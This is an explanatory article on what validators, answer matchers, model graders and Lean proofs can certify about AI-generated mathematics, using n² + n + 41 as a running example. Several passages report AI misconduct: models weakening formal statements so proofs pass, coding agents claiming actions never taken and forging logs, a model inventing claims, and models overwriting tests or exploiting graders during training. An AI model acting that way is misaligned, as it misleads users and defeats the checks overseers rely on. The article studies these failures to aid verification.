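# What mechanical checking and formal proof can certify about AI-generated mathematics

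## Three ways to back a mathematical claim

Mathematicians accept a claim as a theorem when someone has proved it, meaning that a chain of valid steps leads to it from definitions and established results. Examples are not enough. Adding many pairs of even numbers and getting an even number each time doesn't rule out an exception, but a proof explains why there can't be one. Finding a proof can take centuries. A referee, a colleague or a computer program then checks whether its steps hold, and it can take years to get a check that people trust.

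Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, combined hundreds of pages of mathematics with extensive computer calculation. The Indian Express recounted in October 2026 that the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it after years of work. Hales writes in his retrospective, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), that full publication came nearly eight years after submission, and that frustration with the delay led him to start a project to have a computer check the proof. A large group finished that work in 2014. Mathematicians can also accept a wrong proof. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Propositions*, a chapter of a university textbook, mention a published proof of the four colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ) that stood for ten years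 in the nineteenth century before anyone found the mistake.

AI systems now produce their own mathematical claims and proofs, and the backing for them varies widely. Sometimes the only backing is a *model assertion*, meaning that an AI model wrote that the claim is true, perhaps with pages of argument. Sometimes a *validator* has returned a pass. A validator is a program that applies fixed rules or arithmetic to an answer or object and passes or fails it. And sometimes there is a *formal proof*, written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The same mathematical statement can have any of these kinds of backing.

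In late 2026 the difference matters in practice, because AI proofs arrive by the hundred and some are too long for any person to read. A headline could describe any of them as "AI proves theorem", whatever backs the claim. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on a single day in October, and about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to The Indian Express. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, came out in November as roughly 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports a later version of about 76,000 lines, which is still hard to read. OpenAI also says that its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins much of particle physics, but the company was still withholding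 the 1,147-page argument when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* appeared in early November.

### One polynomial, tested and asserted

A small example shows how the routes differ. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Lehman and colleagues use this claim to teach the difference between evidence and proof. The claim holds at first, with n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 giving 41, 43, 47 and 53, and n = 20 giving 461, all of which are prime.

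Suppose someone asks a language model whether the claim is true, and the model says it is. The reply might mention that Euler studied a closely related polynomial, list the first dozen values correctly, and then state confidently that the claim holds for all n. Everything except that last statement could be accurate, but the reader would still have only a model assertion, however long or confident the reply. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, the art scholar Klowden and the mathematician Tao (2026) observe that AI-generated mathematics can look flawless while making fundamental mistakes, such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. Models have improved quickly since they wrote this in March. A lower error rate makes a model's assertion more likely to be correct, but the assertion is still not a check. A second model's agreement is also only an assertion.

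Now suppose that someone writes a validator. The program takes each n from 0 to 39, computes n² + n + 41, and looks for a divisor by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on up to the square root of the value. (A number that is not prime always has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, so even for 1601, the value at n = 39, the program can stop at 40.) All 40 cases pass. One more step in the loop changes the result:

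40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × (40 + 1) + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681.

So the value at n = 40 is not prime, and the claim is false. It also fails at n = 41, where the value is 41 × 43. More generally, if n = 41k for some positive whole number k, the value is 41 × (41k² + k + 1), which is not prime. Lehman and colleagues add that no non-constant polynomial with integer coefficients gives a prime at every whole number from 0 upward.

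If the program contains no error, its 40 passes establish the bounded statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, because it tried every case in that range. The general statement covers infinitely many cases, and the passes don't show whether it holds for any n above 39. The program would have printed the same 40 passes if the general statement had been true.

Mathematicians let long runs of successful checks guide their guesses. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, holds for all numbers up to 10¹⁸ according to Lehman and colleagues, which is at least a reason to keep looking for a proof. But how much confidence such a run justifies depends on how large the smallest counterexample could be, and usually nobody knows. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers, and it took 218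 years to find one. For the equation 313(x³ + y³) = z³, the smallest solution in positive whole numbers has more than 1,000 digits, so a program that tried candidates in order of size would not reach it in the time any computer could keep running.

The counterexample to Euler's conjecture, a = 95,800, b = 217,519, c = 414,560 and d = 422,481, also shows a validator at its strongest, because anyone can confirm it without knowing how it was found or trusting the person who found it. A program raises each number to the fourth power, adds the first three results and compares the sum with the last. Meyer (2005) shows this computation on a lecture slide with the computer's output, "true". Such numbers are a *certificate*, an object supplied with a claim that lets a simple program confirm the claim. For the polynomial, the certificate that refutes the general statement is the number 40 together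 with the factorization 41 × 41. A single counterexample is enough to refute a statement about all n, but proving one from finitely many confirmed cases requires a further argument that covers the rest.

A validator can also compare a model's final answer with a *reference answer*, the stored answer to a set problem. This works for questions whose answer is a number or a short expression, but much of research mathematics is not like that. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts short-answer mathematics with the ten research problems that the company's model attempted, which required complete arguments in specialized fields. It adds that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

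### What a proof assistant can certify here

A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language and a program checks them. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are well-known examples, and most of the AI-generated formal proofs of 2026 discussed here are in Lean. The most important part is the *kernel*, the small piece of the software that checks every step of the finished proof. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs in their fully spelled-out form. Users seldom write that form by hand and instead use *tactics*, helper programs that construct it for them. Because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, a bug in a tactic can waste a user's time but cannot by itself get a false theorem past the kernel.

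A language model produces text statistically and can go wrong at any point, but the kernel applies a fixed set of rules and rejects any step that breaks them, however plausible the step looks. This partly addresses the natural worry that one computer is just checking another's work.

Lean could certify the bounded statement about the polynomial. The manual describes a tactic called `decide`, which proves certain statements by evaluating them. A statement about 40 particular numbers is in principle of that kind, though the manual warns that the evaluation can get stuck and a user may need another method. Lean would reach the same conclusion as the validator, but the reader would have to trust a kernel that many people use and whose results other programs can recheck, rather than a test program written for this one check and the programming language that ran it. The difference is smaller when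 `decide` runs in its faster mode, which executes compiled code and accepts the result on trust.

Lean could also certify the negation of the general statement. The proof would take n = 40, compute 1681, and show that 41 divides it. Nobody could then formally prove the general statement as well, unless Lean's logic or kernel were defective. By contrast, a failed attempt to prove the general statement in Lean would settle nothing, since people and models also fail to prove true statements.

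A formal proof still has premises. An *axiom* is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Lean's manual lists three standard ones, and users may add others. Someone could declare as an axiom that n² + n + 41 is always prime and then "prove" the general claim in one line. The kernel would accept the proof because the claim does follow from the axiom. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem would reveal the added one.

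A wrong definition can do similar damage and is harder to spot. The *formal statement* is the claim as written in the proof assistant's language, together with all the definitions it uses, including here the definition of "prime". If a careless file defined "prime" to mean "odd", the general statement would have a valid proof: n² + n equals n(n + 1), a product of two neighbouring whole numbers, one of which is even, so adding 41 always gives an odd number. The kernel would correctly certify a different statement from the one the reader had in mind. For this reason the manual tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what it means, and the groups that examined the Riemann Hypothesis proof vouched for "both the statement and the proof", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*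 (2026).

Shared definitions lower this risk. *Mathlib* is the main human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems for Lean. A formal statement that takes "prime" from Mathlib relies on a definition that many others have read and used. The company Math Inc. reports in *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) that Mathlib has had over 600 contributors since 2017 and contains about 2 million lines.

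The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of something false, such as a "proof" that 1681 is prime. Most bugs in a proof assistant instead cause crashes or make the software reject good proofs, which wastes time but doesn't certify anything false. The usual defence against soundness bugs is an *independent checker*, a separately written program that rechecks a proof the main kernel has already accepted. Lean's underlying theory is simple enough for other people to implement, and several programs written by different people are unlikely to share the same error.

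Until recently the great obstacle to all this was labour. Klowden and Tao estimate that turning an ordinary written proof into a formal one typically takes five to ten times as long as writing the proof in the first place, and Hales, whom The Indian Express quotes, puts the Kepler project at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. *Autoformalization*, the translation of written mathematics into a formal language by an AI system, has changed the scale of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's existing proof. The result ran to 13 million lines, more than six times the figure that Math Inc. gave for the whole of Mathlib. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an arrangement in which one model both found the arguments and afterwards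 formalized them. (OpenAI calls the resulting Lean files certificates, a wider use of the word than the one above.)

In such an arrangement the kernel checks the formal proof, but the model may also have written the formal statement. A model that had trouble proving "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" could instead state the claim only for n up to 39 and prove that. Lean would accept the file, and a reader who saw only "verified in Lean" beside the original sentence would believe something false.

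## What a model's own word establishes

When an AI model writes a proof and nobody checks it, the main evidence that the proof is right is the model's record on similar problems. If 70% of its earlier proofs on comparable problems were right, the next one has roughly a 70% chance of being right.

It can be hard to decide which problems count as similar. First Proof, the project behind the research problems that OpenAI's model attempted, uses questions that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. For its third batch, in October 2026, expert referees judged five AI systems on ten problems. Solutions could pass with small errors that were easy to correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed seven. A system called ProofCouncil passed nine, and the other three passed four, three and none. Ten problems is a small sample, so seven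 passes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

A model's success rate also depends on the subject. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts marked university-level proofs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem about ordinary differential equations but on only 27% of those in combinatorics. Its overall average would mislead a reader about both subjects. A record on problems that people have already solved is also a poor guide to how a model would do on a famous open conjecture.

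The quality of the writing used to help readers judge a mathematical argument. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao said that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasize the wrong things. He added, "But AI has broken that signal." He warned that mathematicians might now accept an argument because it looks rigorous.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

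The simplest way to get more information from a model about its proof is to ask for its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number the same way it generated the proof, so a misunderstanding that produced a false step can also lead it to give that step a high rating. Stated confidence becomes useful once someone has checked the rated proofs and found, for example, that about nine in ten of those rated at 90% are correct.

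A model's reported confidence carries some information about difficulty. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn 2,118 textbooks into about 380,000 questions with proofs, each with a model-reported confidence score. In the last of five curriculum stages, the average score fell from 0.873 on the easiest material to 0.788 on the hardest, but in the first three stages it hardly changed with difficulty. A score of 0.788 doesn't mean a 79% chance of being right, and experts would have to mark a sample to find out what it does mean.

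Another method is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784), and more answers raise this further. This helps remove random errors but does little about consistent ones, because all the samples come from the same model and share its gaps. A model that has wrongly learned that n² + n + 41 is always prime may repeat the mistake in all sixteen of sixteen samples.

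### Self-review and model graders

A model can also review its own proof, which is worth trying because checking a step is often easier than finding it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training the Nemotron model for Olympiad mathematics. The model writes 128 proof attempts, then checks each distinct proof 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks return a readable score and all of those scores are full marks. The researchers still used a jury of three other models to score the results in their experiments. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey on security research, cites earlier evidence that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside ground truth, even when shown their errors.

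A *model grader* is an AI model asked to judge whether an answer or proof is correct. It receives the problem and the proof, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and writes an analysis followed by a verdict. Under one strict prompt printed in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the grader must not fill in gaps itself. It must work through the whole proof, quoting a few sentences at a time and looking for faulty inferences and unjustified claims.

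The grader's verdict is still a model assertion, and the grader may share the writer's errors because models learn from overlapping text and can lack the same knowledge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an ordinary grader on 21 research-grade proofs that experts had judged. It caught the errors in eight of the ten invalid proofs. The other two presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form, and the grader lacked the knowledge to recognize them as false. A proof with one false intermediate claim can be hard to catch because, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, every later step may follow correctly from it.

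Being good at writing proofs doesn't guarantee being good at grading them. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 rarely left an argument structurally incomplete in its own proofs, yet it accepted 25 structurally incomplete proofs by other models. Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders showed almost no bias towards proofs from their own company's models, after controlling for proof quality and how strict each grader was. Using another company's model as the grader therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, since both models may have the same gap in their knowledge.

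### What a grader's acceptance is worth

How much should a reader's confidence rise when a grader accepts a proof? Bayes' rule gives the answer from three numbers: how often the writer is right, how often the grader accepts right proofs, and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model's proofs are right 70% of the time, and a grader accepts 95% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, 700 are right and the grader accepts 665 of them. It also accepts 60 of the 300 wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are right is

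665 / (665 + 60) = 0.917, or about 92%.

So the grader has helped a good deal, though about one accepted proof in twelve is still wrong.

If the same pair is given harder problems and only 30% of 1,000 proofs are right, the grader accepts 285 right proofs and 140 wrong ones, so the share of accepted proofs that are right falls to 67%. If only 10% are right, that share falls to 35%, even though the grader's error rates haven't changed. In practice the grader will probably get worse on harder problems too. If it accepts 40% of wrong proofs when 30% of the proofs are right, an accepted proof has about a 50% chance of being right.

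The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the proof *because* it passed. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but submits ten different wrong proofs, and the grader has an independent 20% chance of accepting each. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Someone who sees an accepted proof without knowing about the other nine will trust it far too much.

Training can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits from a table, but the program that rewarded it checked only the last pair, so a wrong answer with the right last pair earned the same reward as a correct answer. Gonzalez and colleagues found that two of their seven model graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. Training a proof-writing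 model on either grader's scores could therefore reward the typesetting. If training raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from 20% to 60%, the 92% in the example would fall to 79%. If it raised that share to 95%, the grader would accept right and wrong proofs equally often, and the figure would fall back to 70%.

### How graders compare with experts

In late 2025, model graders accepted many incorrect proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 99% of correct proofs in one test, but that only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Gonzalez and colleagues then ran a larger study in which five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts and seven models graded them. The best model grader overall, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of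 the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. The model graders tended to be too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept proofs that omit routine steps.

More recent models do better, though the studies use different proofs, so their results aren't directly comparable. In July 2026 Kong and colleagues tested graders on 888 expert-marked proofs. They had picked these proofs because an AI checker gave inconsistent verdicts on them, so error rates on ordinary proofs would probably be lower. In October, Fang and colleagues had experts mark 600 answers to textbook problems without seeing the grader's verdicts. Their grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a reference solution, reviewed each answer eight times, and rejected it if any review raised an objection.

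The table applies the Bayes calculation to these graders, assuming in each case that the writer is right 70% of the time. The first two figures in the Luna row are estimates calculated from the published results.

| Grader | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort (Kong and colleagues) | 79% | 27% | 87% |
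| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Kong and colleagues) | 78% | 29% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Kong and colleagues) | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Kong and colleagues) | 96% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, eight reviews (Fang and colleagues) | about 80% | about 7% | about 96% |

In the study itself, only 48% of the answers were right, and 8.7% of the answers Luna accepted were wrong. Fang and colleagues call this 8.7% the "false-acceptance rate". It differs from the 7% in the table, which is the share of *wrong* answers that Luna accepted.

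Their data also show that repeated reviews tend to miss the same errors. All eight reviews found an error in about 60% of the wrong answers, and all eight missed it in about 7%. On average, a single review missed the error in at most about a third of the wrong answers. If the misses had been independent, all eight reviews would have missed the error in roughly one wrong answer in 9,000. The real figure is hundreds of times higher because some errors are hard for this grader to detect in every review. Eight reviews are more reliable than one, but much less reliable than eight independent referees.

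Luna's result also depended on having a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured the difference it makes. They planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared the models' marks with experts' marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none got above 0.53 without them. Taking the most common of 16 marks improved agreement only slightly. The graders in the table are from the generation before GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may well do better, but someone would have to measure that against experts too.

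Graders also reject good proofs. In the study by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things such as a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared proofs with a longer human one and marked them as missing a case, but two experts on the research team found that the proofs covered exactly what the statement asked for. Experts sometimes disagree with each other too. In the study by Fang and colleagues, two experts agreed on 89% of the answers they both marked, while agreement between experts and the grader was 86%.

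### Reports of checks that never happened

A model may also claim to have checked something. It might write of the polynomial, "I ran a program for every n up to 1,000 and all the values were prime." A working program would have found that the value at n = 40 is not prime. Most false reports are harder to expose, and readers are likely to trust them more than a plain statement of confidence because they sound like a validator's result.

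The clearest counts of unsupported claims by AI models come from software rather than mathematics. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues failures of AI coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf. It lists 86 cases in which an agent claimed without evidence to have taken an action or investigated a problem. In one, the agent kept saying it had undone an unauthorized change. In 53 cases an agent forged evidence, such as a fake log, and in 50 it presented flawed or unverified work with great authority. Because the paper collects only failures, these counts don't show how often agents do this in normal use.

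A model's unsupported claims can be hard to notice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes one session in which Claude Fable 5 gave its user accurate tables taken from result files and, in the same tone, three unsupported claims, including an invented account of what one script did. The model did not admit that it had made the claims up until the user noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents.

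Sometimes a check does run, but the model has tampered with it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models overwrote tests or changed scoring functions to get a pass. The surrounding software can also produce a false record. In an automated proof search described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), a model wrongly claimed to have solved a problem, and two model graders rejected the proof for mathematical reasons. A third failed with a technical error, which the system stored as another rejection, so the record showed three reviews when only two had taken place.

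The remedy is to look at output that the checking program itself saved where the model couldn't edit it, rather than rely on the model's account of the check. Without that output, the only evidence for "I verified this" is the model's own statement.

### Why use graders at all

Graders have a large advantage over proof assistants because they can read ordinary mathematical prose. Nobody has to translate the argument into a formal language or build a library of definitions for a field that Mathlib doesn't yet cover. Graders can also be cheap. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive open models a reference proof and a marking guide for each problem. On a sample of 200 Olympiad proofs, two of the three agreed with human pass/fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at between a quarter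 and a hundredth of the cost. On the full set of 1,000, when all three had to accept a proof, 85.5% of the accepted proofs were correct. A majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs, 91.2% of them.

That makes graders useful for deciding what an expert should read first. First Proof assigned two or three referees to each submission in its third batch, and a wrong proof could score below a blank page, partly because reading it takes up the referees' time. A grader could remove many of the bad proofs before the referees read them. When all eight of Luna's reviews found an error, the experts rejected the answer 97% of the time.

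A rejection can also be easier to check than an acceptance. Gonzalez and colleagues describe models that assumed a graph was finite so that an induction would end, although the problem didn't say the graph was finite. If a grader points to that assumption, a reader can compare it with the problem and see the mistake without trusting the grader. The reader still needs to check the stated reason, because it may be wrong even when the verdict is right. In the study by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation also matched the experts' account of the error for only 55%.

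## Comparing a final answer with a reference answer

When the answer to a problem is a number or a short expression, a validator can compare a model's final answer with the reference answer without checking the argument. Benchmarks use these validators, called *answer matchers*, to score models. Developers also use them in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program rewards some of a model's responses, making similar responses more likely.

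An answer matcher applies fixed rules, so unlike most model graders it gives the same verdict every time. But the same number can be written in many ways, and the rules must accept all of them and nothing else. Math-Verify, a widely used matcher from the AI company Hugging Face, extracts the answer, converts it to a common mathematical form and compares it with the reference, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, and each of these steps can go wrong.

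### Matching an answer of 1/2

A grading program first has to find the model's answer in the response, usually by looking for a set phrase or for the box that many models put around their final result. If the model puts its answer anywhere else, the program finds nothing and marks the response wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes an older matcher that required every response to end with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." It extracted nothing from a response that ended "So it's 1/9". A wrong answer can also pass. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the program takes the last number in the response, then "the answer is 1/3, not 1/2" passes.

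Normalization then removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or two typesetting commands for the same fraction. After that, the simplest matchers check whether the two strings are identical. If the reference answer is 1/2, the answers 0.5, 2/4, 50% and √2/√8 all fail this test even though they are equal to it. Some normalizers have a special rule that turns 0.5 into 1/2, but that rule doesn't turn 0.25 into 1/4.

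A better matcher calculates the value of each expression, so it accepts 0.5, 2/4 and √2/√8 as equal to 1/2 (√2/√8 = √(1/4) = 1/2). Computers store most square roots approximately, so the matcher has to allow a small difference, called a tolerance, which means it also accepts some wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four matchers, one of which treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so 0.50001 equals 1/2. When the reference was a whole number of 10,000 or more, this matcher accepted every answer that was off by one, which is a serious fault if the question asks for an exact count.

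An answer of 50% matches a reference answer of one half only if the program can parse the percent sign. Xin tested Math-Verify on 20 percentages, and it accepted all of them in its default configuration and none in another. According to its documentation, HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* allows percentages a tolerance of one part in a thousand, compared with one in a billion for other numbers, so it would accept 50.04% as one half.

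The last method uses computer algebra. The program subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies, and accepts the answer if the result is exactly zero. This avoids rounding and also works for expressions with variables, which have no single value to calculate.

| Model's answer | Equal to 1/2? | Comparing strings | Comparing values | Comparing symbolic forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
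| 2/4 | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 50% | yes | rejects | accepts if it can read "%" | accepts if it can read "%" |
| √2/√8 | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 0.50001 | no | rejects | accepts if the tolerance is one part in 10,000 | rejects |

Some matchers try these comparisons in order and stop at the first success. In that case, 0.50001 passes the numerical comparison, and the symbolic comparison that would have rejected it never runs.

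Even exact equality can be the wrong test. If the task is to write 12/24 in lowest terms, 2/4 has the right value but is wrong because it can be reduced further. The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) gives x² − 2x + 1 as an answer that a symbolic matcher correctly accepts when the reference is (x − 1)². That is reasonable for most questions, but if the question was "factor x² − 2x + 1", a model could pass by repeating the expression it was given.

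### How often matchers are wrong

A matcher can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. To measure the first kind of error, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. The four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites in the forms they claim to handle. In Math-Verify's default configuration, 93% of the wrong rejections came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Real models don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so the percentages aren't error rates for everyday use. But they show that two benchmark scores may not be comparable unless the same matcher, with the same settings, produced both.

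*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* shows how much the choice of scorer can change a score. It scores the same 4,000 responses by the model Qwen3-8B to 500 problems in three ways. A matcher that looked only for the phrase "Answer:" and compared strings marked 18.55% of the responses correct. Looking for boxed answers as well raised the score to 78.15%, and symbolic comparison raised it to 96.35%.

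The post then reports the model's scores after further training to shorten its responses. The score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the first matcher but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under the third. The training had mainly changed how the model laid out its answers, but someone who saw only the first matcher's scores would conclude that it had made the model far better at mathematics. Most of the fall under the third matcher was an extraction problem, since a second search for the answer recovered 3.2 points.

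Such errors can also change how models rank. When Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard with Math-Verify, scores rose by an average of 4.66 points, but scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old matcher couldn't extract their boxed answers.

Several studies have measured errors on responses that models wrote. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three rule-based matchers on answers to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct, after confirming that it agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,000. About 99% or more of the answers the matchers accepted were correct. But the matchers accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the matcher and dataset, and only 35% to 58% on a set of general science questions. One rejected answer gave an angle as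 45° where the reference was π/4. The matchers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved problems whose answers were harder to match.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected about 226,000 responses that a rule-based matcher had marked wrong and asked two AI models to judge them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on only one. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

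The 38.5% is easy to misread. It is the share of *rejected* answers that were right, and the share of right answers that a matcher rejects can be much smaller. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and a matcher rejects 14% of the right ones and all of the wrong ones. It then rejects 98 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and the share of rejections that are mistakes is

98 / (98 + 300) = 0.246, or about 25%.

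This share grows as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to reject. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, the same matcher would reject 126 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes.

Model graders tend to accept wrong answers, whereas rule-based matchers tend to reject correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two on 500 problems. The rule-based matcher wrongly rejected 52 answers, including 0.028672 where the reference was the exactly equal 448/15625, and wrongly accepted none. A model grader wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same tendency in a survey of 58 studies, with exceptions in both directions, such as a matcher that accepted answers off by one. A pass from a good matcher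 is therefore strong evidence that the answer equals the reference, but a fail is often worth rechecking.

This suggests having a program apply the rules first and a model grader check only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues found that this combination recovered about three more right answers in every hundred, and more than 95% of all accepted answers were still right. It also raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. The benefit is probably greatest where answers are hard to match. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that the choice between rules and a model grader matters much more when training on such answers than on the mostly numerical answers of competition problems.

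The combination has a risk, however. When Huang and colleagues used a grader trained for the job, it did better on a fixed set of answers, but during reinforcement learning the model being trained found text patterns that made the grader accept wrong answers. Models can also learn to get around false rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

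### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a perfect matcher can establish only that the model's answer equals the stored one. If the stored answer is 1/3 but the correct answer is 1/2, the matcher will mark 1/2 wrong and 1/3 right.

Even carefully made benchmarks can have many wrong reference answers. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organization Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were checking them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the revision of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems.

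Some of these errors may have been in the wording of a problem rather than in its stored answer. If the wording is wrong, the stored answer may be correct for a different problem from the one the model sees. Better matching would not have fixed either kind of error. FrontierMath already avoids most problems of extraction and notation by having the model submit a short program that returns the answer as an object of a stated type, often a whole number.

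The errors were probably harder to find because the problems were so difficult. Few people can check an answer that takes a specialist a day to work out, and they have to redo much of the work. The revision raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. The old version may therefore have ranked models more reliably than it measured how many problems each could solve.

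Wrong reference answers also make high scores harder to interpret. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a solver that makes no mistakes scores 90%. A model that scores 95% must have matched at least half of the wrong answers, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as their authors or because it saw the reference answers in training.

Strong models can help find such errors. When several of them give the same answer and it differs from the reference, their agreement doesn't prove the reference wrong, but the benchmark's maintainers should recheck that problem first. The models that Xu and colleagues used to recheck rejected responses also found three questions with wrong reference answers.

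### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student simplifying 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and get 1/4. The answer is right, so a matcher with 1/4 as its reference will accept it, but the method is nonsense. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the right answer is 1/2.

AI models do something similar, usually less crudely. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often. Its benchmark, IneqMath, turns statements that would normally need a proof into questions with a short answer. For example, instead of proving that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b, the model might have to find the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds.

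A model can reach the right answer, 2, without a proof. With a = b = 1, the left side is 2 and √(ab) is 1, so C can't be larger than 2. A model that answers "2" after testing only this case hasn't shown that the inequality holds for all the others, just as 40 primes in a row didn't show that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

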